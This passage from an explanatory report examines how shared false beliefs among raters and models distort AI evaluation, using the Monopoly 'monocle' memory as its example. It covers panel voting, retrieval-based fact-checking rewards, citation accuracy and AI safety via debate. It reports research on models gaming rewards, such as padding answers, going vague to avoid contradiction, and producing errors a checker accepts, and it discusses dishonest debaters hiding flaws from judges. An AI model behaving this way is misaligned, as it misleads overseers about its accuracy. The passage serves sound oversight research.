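In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) commissioned another review of biology, chemistry and health questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues consider closer to FutureHouse's approach. They also argue that such disagreement is normal on difficult questions, and that physicians often disagree about complex cases.

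The reply explains part of the gap between the two figures, but it does not show that the disputed answers are right. FutureHouse had asked whether the literature contradicted an answer, not whether reviewers disliked it. Even the lower figure is a high error rate for an answer key. If 18 answers in 100 were wrong, a model that scored 90% would have to match at least 8 of the wrong ones, so a very high score would be evidence of shared error.

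### Running a panel

The difference between 18% and 25% came from the rule for how many objections it takes to reject an answer, and every panel needs such a rule. Suppose five experts work independently and each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular error. At least one of them will notice it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), but a majority will notice it only 32% of the time, so a majority vote misses many errors that someone on the panel noticed. However, if each expert also wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, at least one will object to 23% of them. A single objection is therefore a better reason to check an answer than to reject it.

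These figures depend on the experts working alone. Suppose instead that they speak in turn, and when the first one approves a faulty answer, each of the others becomes half as likely to notice the error. The chance that nobody notices it rises from 8% to 25%. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found that letting people communicate makes a crowd less accurate, presumably because their errors become related.

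The model's answer can influence an expert in the same way. Amoei and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which physicians who saw incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, even after 20 hours of training in using AI. In ordinary rating, people can't avoid this influence because they read the model's answer before forming a view. Experts on a panel should give their own answers before seeing the model's, as the doctors do in the audit.

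Members can then confer about their reasons. They should change their minds if another member is looking at the box, but not just because four others remember a monocle. The organiser should keep the original answers to measure how often discussion turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If a doctor and a model still disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend sending the case to a second doctor who has not been involved.

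The organiser also has to decide how much each member's vote should count. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for the case in which the voters' errors are independent once the truth is given. For a yes-or-no question, a voter who is right with probability x should get the weight

w = ln(x / (1 − x))

An expert who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the expert outvotes seven such laypeople. Someone who is right only 35% of the time gets −0.62, so their vote counts against the answer they choose.

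It is hard to know x for a particular question. People who are right about 90% of trivia but only 35% of trick questions would get a weight of 2.20 from their overall record, and the panel would confidently endorse the monocle. The formula also gives too much weight to experts who share a misconception, because their errors are not independent. Experts from one department who learned from the same textbook add little to the effective panel size. It makes sense to choose members who learned the subject in different ways, such as a researcher and a practitioner.

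### The surprisingly popular answer

When only a minority of a panel knows the truth, the organiser may still be able to identify it with Prelec and colleagues' "surprisingly popular" method. This method selects the answer that gets more votes than the panel's members predicted.

Suppose 65% of raters say the mascot has a monocle, and raters predict on average that 80% will say so. The average prediction for "no monocle" is then 20%, but 35% of raters choose it. Because that is 15 points more than predicted, the method selects "no monocle" even though it lost the vote by almost two to one.

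#### Why the method should work

Prelec and colleagues justify the method by comparing the real world with one in which the other answer is true. Suppose that 95% of people would remember a monocle if the mascot had one, and that 65% remember one although he does not. Everybody knows both percentages and starts out 60% sure that there is a monocle. By Bayes' rule, a person who remembers one then becomes

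0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65) = 69%

sure of it. That person expects 95% of people to say "monocle" with probability 0.69 and 65% with probability 0.31, and so predicts about 86%. A person who remembers no monocle is only 18% sure that there is one and predicts about 70%. Weighted by the size of the two groups, the average prediction is 80%.

The exact numbers don't matter much. Every prediction must lie between 65% and 95%, so the average is above the true 65% unless everyone is certain of the truth. People therefore overestimate the false answer's share of the vote and underestimate the true answer's share.

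Votes and confidence alone cannot do this, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. Prelec and colleagues show this limit with simplified versions of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
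| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |

Only the predictions differ between the two questions. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia, so the method answers both correctly.

#### What it assumes

The argument works only if votes carry some information, so that more people would say "monocle" if he had one than if he did not. People must also answer honestly and have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each case. With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so a more complex formula is needed.

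Raters do not have to reason as carefully as in the example. If those who remember a monocle expect 90% of people to agree with them, the method succeeds as long as the others expect more than about 19% to remember one. A bigger threat is that some raters find the prediction hard and write 50%. If half of the raters did that and the other half averaged 80%, the overall prediction would be 65%, the same as the vote, and the method would not produce an answer.

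A rater might also lie about their prediction to help a favoured answer win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer as ln(actual share / predicted share). "No monocle" would score ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, and "monocle" ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21.

#### Results with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, counting a question again when a different group answered it. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest, at 48%, when students judged whether each state's biggest city was its capital. Many people know that others often mistake the biggest city for the capital, so these questions suited the method.

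On 80 general knowledge questions, the gain was only 14%. The researchers had balanced the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half, which left many errors to correct. But the predictions fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, so they could seldom overturn a vote. This was the only study that recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Those participants probably resemble paid raters more closely than students at MIT and Princeton do.

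The method also helped panels of experts. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were malignant, and the surprisingly popular diagnosis agreed with the biopsies better than the majority diagnosis did. With the artworks, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the panel's bias towards low prices.

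#### When nobody knows

The method finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have. If nobody has seen the mascot's face clearly, and the 35% who say "no monocle" are guessing, then the same share would say so if he did wear one. Careful predictions of that share would also average 35%, and chance would decide which answer came out slightly ahead. If the evidence itself is misleading, the method can choose the wrong answer by a clear margin.

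Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested a similar case on language models with 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended. The surprisingly popular answers were no better than chance, and no other way of combining the models' answers beat chance either.

### Language models as the crowd

The method has had little success with language models on questions that do have known answers. In the same experiments, the opposite of its choice was usually right on expert questions, but this is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The expert questions were 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the organisers had selected because models got them wrong, so any rule that followed the models would do badly on them and reversing it would do well. An appendix reports large gains from the method on these questions, but the tables for individual models show accuracy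 of only 8–29%, much the same as majority voting.

Ai and colleagues compared the method with majority voting in 16 combinations of four models. The method did better in 15 combinations on a dataset of preferences between answers, but worse in all 16 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They argue that models have fewer systematic biases than people, so the method has less to correct. Their main proof that majority voting should do better assumes that models' errors are independent given the true answer, which rules out most shared errors.

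The experiment also left out the most useful part of the method, asking the models for predictions. Ai and colleagues instead estimated the predictions from how often one model's answer occurred alongside another's across the whole dataset, so a prediction could not reflect that a particular question was a well-known trap.

Their results show that voting often fails to correct errors that models share. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option, the majority vote was right 17% of the time. Weighting each model's vote by its estimated accuracy raised this to only 25%.

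In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items and predict one another's answers. The surprisingly popular method and several variants of the truth serum were all about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. A smaller test that included questions from TruthfulQA showed the same pattern. However, the truth serum variants reduced by 21–32% the gap between how certain the panel appeared and how often it was right, so the predictions had some value as a measure of doubt.

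Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions this way, to flag questions that need a document search or a person's attention. A developer could do the same with human raters by looking for people who vote against the answer they expect most others to give. In the monocle example, a third of the raters would do this, and the developer could ask them what they know before counting any votes.

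## Does checking against retrieved sources remove the dependence on intuition?

The best reason a panel member can give for saying that the Monopoly mascot has no monocle is that they looked at the box. A fact-checking program can do something similar for every claim in an answer by fetching documents and comparing the claim with them. Researchers call the fetching step retrieval, and they call it retrieval grounding when an answer, or the check on it, must rest on the fetched documents.

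Retrieval replaces the judgment of whether a claim sounds right with smaller judgments. A person or a model still has to decide what to search for, which documents to trust, and whether a passage supports the claim, and a false belief can affect each decision.

### Checking one claim at a time

*FActScore* (2023) introduced an early version of this check for long answers. The method splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, because a sentence can be partly true. It then looks for support for each one in a chosen collection of documents:

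score = atomic facts that the documents support / all atomic facts in the answer

An answer that gives the mascot a top hat, a morning suit, a bow tie and a monocle contains four atomic facts. If the documents support only the first three, the score is 75%. In a history of the game with 50 atomic facts, the same mistake would lower the score by only two percentage points.

The score measures precision and doesn't count what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by omitting anything doubtful. The score also depends on which documents are in the collection. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the method: nobody can reasonably dispute whether a document supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the documents don't contradict one another. The last assumption is false for the monocle if the collection includes both an accurate description of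 the mascot and a mistaken one.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2024 methods, SAFE and VeriScore, as following much the same pattern. VeriScore uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check a wider range of topics but is exposed to more unreliable pages.

### Turning the verdicts into a reward

Once a program can score answers, developers can train a model on the scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The reward in their main experiment was

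reward = F / (T + 1) + 0.1 × J

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. J is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also cut the time VeriScore needs to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training.

Across six tests, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 68%, and the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29. GPT-4o, judging overall quality, rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's 54% of the time.

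The term with J is there because a model can be accurate without being useful. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded only precision, the share of claims that were supported, precision reached 70%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported facts raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements.

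The same term also lets unaided judgement affect the reward. Suppose the search results support everything in the mascot answer except the monocle. The answer with the monocle earns 3/5, or 0.60, and the answer without it earns 3/4, or 0.75. A judge who prefers the answer with the monocle can add only 0.1, so the correct answer still wins. But if the monocle is the one false claim among 30, the two answers earn 0.94 and 0.97, and the judge's preference can determine which one wins.

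#### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A model judge checks the whole answer against the retrieved passages. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds even one, however long the answer is. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, with this reward and compared it with two other rewards.

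| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Preference rate on a general chat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Model judge without documents | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The judge in the second row scored answers from 0 to 10 without using sources. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1. Training on this judge's scores made long answers slightly less accurate.

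The all-or-nothing reward affected which claims the model made more than how many facts it could recall. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training. When the KL coefficient was too small, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict.

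When raters and the model share an error, declining to answer is an improvement, because a model that doesn't mention the monocle can't reinforce the belief in it. But the model learns to decline from the reward only if the retrieved passages contradict that belief.

The short-answer results are more reliable because those questions have answer keys. For long answers, model judges produced the figures by reading retrieved documents, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their figures. Those figures show that the answers agree better with what a search returns. For most facts, that means the answers are more accurate, but an answer that repeated a falsehood found on popular pages would also count as a gain.

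Newer work builds on both rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses them as baselines for its method. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by basing the reward on verified facts that the original model could already express. If the monocle wrongly passed verification, the mistake would carry into every later round of training.

### The monocle claim, document by document

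The verdict on the monocle claim depends on the document and the rule. VeriScore requires support for a claim, while the all-or-nothing check requires only that nothing contradicts it. The table applies both rules to two opposite claims.

| Retrieved document | Rule | "He wears a monocle" | "He has no monocle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of his clothes that doesn't mention a monocle | Needs support | fails | fails |
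| | Must not be contradicted | passes | passes |
| A page stating that he has never worn one | Needs support | fails | passes |
| | Must not be contradicted | fails | passes |
| A page that repeats the false memory | Needs support | passes | fails |
| | Must not be contradicted | passes | fails |

The first document is the most common kind, because people who describe a character list what he wears and not everything he lacks. A checker that requires support from the document will reject the claim that he wears a monocle, but it will also reject an answer that correctly says he doesn't. The checker could reasonably infer that a full description would have mentioned a monocle, but then it is again judging what is likely.

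Documents that correct the monocle mistake, such as the University of Chicago's article, exist because the mistake is famous. Nobody has published a similar correction for most of the details that a model might wrongly add to a minor character.

The third kind is also easy to find. One blog post about the Mandela effect describes the Monopoly mascot as wearing a top hat and monocle. A checker usually reads short passages instead of whole pages, so it could retrieve such a description without any correction that follows it. In 2017 a protester dressed as Mr. Monopoly, with an added monocle, drew wide press coverage by sitting behind the head of the credit agency Equifax at a US Senate hearing. A checker that accepts any picture labelled "Monopoly man" could take a photo of the protester as evidence that the mascot wears a monocle.

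When the only source is a mistaken page, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward reverses and favors the monocle answer, which earns 4/5, or 0.80, against 0.75 for the answer that leaves the monocle out. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both answers earn 1 and only an answer that denies the monocle earns 0, so training would discourage the correction but not the error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which average reward can rise while performance on the real task declines as a model produces more of the errors that its checker accepts.

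An official picture from the game avoids most of these difficulties because it shows that the character has no monocle. But a text-based checker can't use the picture, and a model that reads images may recognise the character and answer from memory, as some models did when they identified Kennedy in a photograph of a stranger's face. Asking "What is around his eyes?" should be safer than asking "Is he wearing his monocle?"

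### How the search brings the error back

The sources a checker finds depend on its search terms. A search for "Monopoly man monocle" will favour pages that discuss a monocle, while a search for "Monopoly mascot official artwork" will favour pictures of the mascot.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a model's stance affects fact-checking when the model, Llama 3.1, writes a short document to guide the search. They told the model to support the claim, refute it or stay neutral. About half of the evidence retrieved under each stance was unique to that stance. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it considered false, so its own beliefs skewed the search even without a biased instruction. The final verdicts stayed stable, which suggests that the system usually found enough evidence whichever stance the model took. This safeguard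 is weaker for obscure claims with few relevant pages.

The training method of Chen, Asai and colleagues has a related weakness. To save time, they collected documents for each prompt in advance by searching Google with a reference response. Their prompts came from a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, so the reference was probably a chatbot's answer. If that chatbot had mentioned a monocle, they would have searched for pages about one.

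The error can also come from the user. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that presupposed them to varying degrees. Models that reason before answering still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the user demanded a piece of writing with evidence for the claim. About 12% of the failures the researchers examined by hand involved invented evidence, nearly all of it in response to requests for a report or article.

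Those models had no documents to consult, and retrieval can help. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a program searched for documents about the claim in a request before the model wrote anything, and blocked the request if they contradicted the claim. The model then produced much less misinformation in every language tested. The method in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also checks before answering, by listing the assumptions in a question and labelling each one true or false. But weak labelling made ordinary question answering worse, because a checker that "corrects" true assumptions spoils answers that would have been right.

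#### Many weak sources against one good one

When a search returns pages that disagree, the checker has to choose. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied this choice using invented people, places and products, so that the models could have no prior beliefs about them. They gave 13 open models a total of 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions from different sources and measured how far the sources shifted the models' answers.

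Most models favoured information from government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. This order is reasonable, and would put the game's publisher above a blog. But simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse it. The researchers devised a training method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

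*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) found a similar weakness. Its researchers added one to three documents containing the same plausible falsehood to the search results, and accuracy fell with each addition. Repetition is weak evidence when pages copy one another or their authors share a false memory. Five blogs that describe a monocle may be no better evidence than one, for the same reason that five raters with the same belief add little to a panel. A checker would do better to count independent origins than pages, but people who write web pages rarely say where they got a detail.

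### When the judge overrules the document

A judge can keep a false belief even after reading an accurate page that contradicts it. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if the prior belief is strong enough, so the error is either being too confident in that belief or treating an authoritative source as weak evidence.

Researchers disagree about how often models favour their memory over a retrieved document. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some experiments in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they followed the document. It also describes an experiment in which models readily accepted a document when it was the only evidence, but favoured their prior belief when some documents supported it and others didn't. A search about the monocle returns that kind of mixture. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that a conflict between document and memory lowered performance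 on every kind of task that required knowledge.

The most useful measurements for shared errors come from Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked seven models to judge claims from fact-checking sites, several times per claim, without evidence. A model counted as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied accurate evidence and measured how often the model corrected a wrong verdict.

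| Model | Corrected when confidently wrong | Corrected when unsure and wrong | Gave up a confident, correct verdict after reading false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 67% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 59% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 40% | 70% |

Models that were confidently wrong stayed wrong in 56–75% of cases, even with accurate evidence. Some of those failures may have happened because the evidence was hard to interpret, so the contrast with the second column is more informative. Six of the seven models corrected themselves noticeably more often when they had been unsure. These models weren't simply resistant to changing their answers, since several gave up true beliefs more readily than false ones (last column).

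All seven models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the result probably overstates the problem for the leading models. Within the Llama 3 family, the largest model balanced the two risks much better than the smaller ones. Models also tended to accept evidence about events after their training more readily than evidence against an existing belief, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 did the opposite. Every claim about recent events in that test was true, so a model inclined to answer "true" would have done well without reading the evidence carefully.

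A short calculation shows why the judge's belief can matter more than the quality of the search. Let b be the share of searches that return only pages repeating an error. Then

share of false claims that pass = b × (acceptance with bad pages) + (1 − b) × (acceptance with accurate pages)

Suppose all the retrieved pages repeat the false claim in 10% of cases (b = 10%), and the judge accepts the claim in 95% of those. If the judge shares the false belief and overrules accurate pages 60% of the time, it passes 64% of the false claims. If it doesn't share the belief and misreads accurate pages 5% of the time, it passes 14%. A perfect search would reduce b to 0, which would lower the first figure only to 60% but the second to 5%.

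#### Taking the evidence away

A checker can also reach a correct verdict from memory, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it used the document. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test this by deleting the sentences that a checker cites and asking it again. A checker that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". They repeat the deletion four times and measure how much of the original accuracy remains.

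On claims about Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o mini kept 45% and 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%. The figures after one deletion overstate how much the models relied on memory, because other sentences in the article may support the same verdict.

Training a checker in the usual way made this much worse. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on claims with their evidence, its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, but it kept 89% of that accuracy after four deletions. It had learned to give the right verdict whether or not the evidence was there. They then trained it on each claim both with and without the evidence, with "not enough information" as the correct response when the evidence was missing. This version was also 96% accurate, but it kept less than 1% of that accuracy after a single deletion.

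The checker's reliance on evidence carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19. On the climate claims, the evidence-dependent checker was 75% accurate, compared with 84% for one trained the usual way, perhaps because it no longer filled gaps from memory. The lower accuracy is worth accepting for someone looking for shared errors, since the memory that fills those gaps also supplies false beliefs like the monocle.

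### Citations that don't support the claim

Most raters encounter retrieved sources as links at the ends of sentences. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the links in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

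As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine.

Their method may make citations look worse than they are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. The relevance check also used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support check did the same, it would have missed evidence further down. Results from other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two. In one, citation accuracy ran from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and in the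 other, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found 40–68% for three AI search engines.

An unsupported claim may still be true, but a link can mislead raters by making the claim look checked. A rater who wrongly remembers the Monopoly mascot wearing a monocle has no reason to open a link to a page about him. The evaluators whom Oliveira and colleagues studied tended to treat the number of references as a sign of quality, so a reward based on such ratings could favour more links even if they support nothing.

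### Where an authoritative record exists

Retrieval works best when one source defines the answer and is complete. Unicode's list of emoji settles whether there is a seahorse emoji, because an emoji that isn't on the list doesn't exist. The text of a law, an official election result and a company's current logo work the same way. For these questions, a developer can specify the source in advance, so neither the checker nor the rater has to choose among search results.

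Even with a retrieved source, someone must judge whether it matches the claim. Whoever wrote the ampoule question in Humanity's Last Exam probably made a mistake at this step. Checking the Monopoly man's monocle takes similar care, because a picture of a costume or a parody is not evidence of how he looks in the standard game.

Scientific and historical questions often have good sources but no complete list of facts. Auditors found no report of snakeflies eating nectar, which is evidence against the claim, but someone may have seen it and not published the observation. For such questions, a checker should be able to return "not found" as a separate verdict, because marking these claims false would reject some that are true but obscure, and accepting them would let invented details through.

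When a record exists, raters can compare the claim with it, and people handled comparison well when they judged images against a prompt. But the passage or picture beside each claim has to be quick to check. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people had the whole story but too little time to check it properly.

Retrieval can't settle whether an explanation is clear, whether a story is moving, or which of several true facts a particular user most needed. Raters still have to judge these, and their preference for familiar wording still affects the result. A developer can at least keep these judgements separate from factual ones by asking raters to score clarity and usefulness, and having factual claims checked against sources separately. If no source settles a factual point, raters should be able to mark it "can't tell". Otherwise they will pick whatever sounds right, and that answer will become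 training data.

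## Can adversarial checking overcome a judge's false belief?

A rater who wrongly remembers the Monopoly mascot with a monocle has no reason to look him up. An opponent who objects to the monocle could give the rater a reason, and researchers have tried several ways to build such objections into checks of AI answers. A critic model reads an answer and points out possible errors. In a two-sided presentation, the judge reads a case for each possible answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and respond to each other before the judge decides. The judge, who may be a person or another model, always makes the final decision, even on points the judge is wrong about.

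### Narrowing a dispute to one point

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

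*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the change, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a shared code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the working system uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version the system uses.

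Debate can save the judge a great deal of work. If a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on through six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down, so the judge rules on only one of them. Irving and colleagues describe this advantage using complexity theory. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class and includes working out who would win many complicated games.

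They also ran a small experiment in which agents competed to convince a program which handwritten digit was in an image, when the program could see only a few of the pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theory behind adversarial checking depends on the judge answering the last, narrowest question correctly. If a long history of Monopoly says that the game's mascot wears a monocle, an honest opponent would point straight to that sentence, but a judge who falsely remembers the monocle would still decide wrongly. Narrowing the dispute further helps only if it leads to something the judge can look at, such as the picture on the box.

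Bayes' rule shows how much the opponent has to achieve:

final odds on the false answer = starting odds × (force of the case for it / force of the case against it)

A judge who is 90% sure that the mascot wears a monocle starts at odds of 9 to 1. Each debater's case shifts those odds toward that debater's side by some factor, which is the strength of the case. If the two cases are equally strong, they cancel out and the judge remains 90% sure. To win, the honest debater needs a case more than nine times as strong as the other side's. A confident denial is unlikely to be that strong, but a picture of the mascot might be.

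### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge has no false belief. Beth Barnes and colleagues tested it with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but still has to guess which step to attack. The guess will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the judge will see the objection fail.

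Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with new rules, called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator assigns each one a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator can reject the conclusion while barely doubting any single step. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find suitable probabilities without much more computation than the prover uses.

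The drawback is that these rules also reject sound arguments with 100 necessary steps, because the estimator can't distinguish them from unsound ones. An honest prover needs a "stable" argument, in which small changes to the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Independent evidence can make an argument stable. If three independent observations are each 90% likely to be right and any two are enough, the conclusion is 97% likely. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

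In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it does not solve the original examples and should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Irving agreed. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. The difficulty is staying safe while still accepting the true ones, and nobody knows how many true claims have stable arguments.

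When many sources repeat one false memory, together they may look like a stable argument even though they aren't independent evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason that debate may not work, since debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

The theory also assumes that the debaters know the same things. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving answered that the two have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. This similarity makes it hard for one to hide something from the other, but it doesn't protect against errors they share. Two copies of a model that believes in the monocle will agree about it, and neither will have a reason to bring it up.

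### If the judge is predictably wrong

Another reader asked what happens if people have a systematic bias. Irving replied that this can make the method unsafe before the debate matters, because debate only speeds up a process that relies on human judgements. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise lists "good human input" among the things debate needs to work.

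A post from the same institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a partial remedy. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. The debater trying to refute a claim may then replace the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. With ideal debaters, a claim wins only if its supporting argument would survive that many wrong answers.

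In the monocle example, this rule would let an opponent strike out the judge's false memory. But an opponent of the true claim could also strike out what the judge saw on the box, so the true claim would need other support, perhaps from the game's cards.

ε also depends on which questions you count. A judge might be wrong about 1% of everyday questions but a much larger share of the unusual ones on which debates end, and trained debaters could learn to steer towards those. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply suggested spending more time and expertise on some of the questions, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. The second approach finds roughly the highest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be lower than the judge's actual error rate.

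### What happened when people read both sides

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The two-answer questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Both experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, which were right on three-quarters of the questions.

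In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to the model and answered again. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. Across both groups, accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

The group that read both arguments finished at 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the other group, but the arguments did not significantly change how much people's accuracy improved. They did make people defer less to the model. The conversation multiplied the odds that people gave to the model's answer by about three in the group that read both arguments and by about five in the other group. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. This result matters most for catching a model's errors, but it came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

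*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found a benefit from presenting separate arguments for both answers. This was the strongest of the simpler alternatives to debate that it tested, and it closed most of the accuracy gap. Much of debate's value may therefore come from hearing a case for each side, and less from the exchange between them.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. But looking for contradictions won't expose an error if the model repeats it consistently.

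#### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In Study 2, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of questions the model suggested investigating. Final accuracy was 73% with this guidance and 74% without it, so the guidance did not help. In the first wave of participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which participants received a bonus for correct answers.

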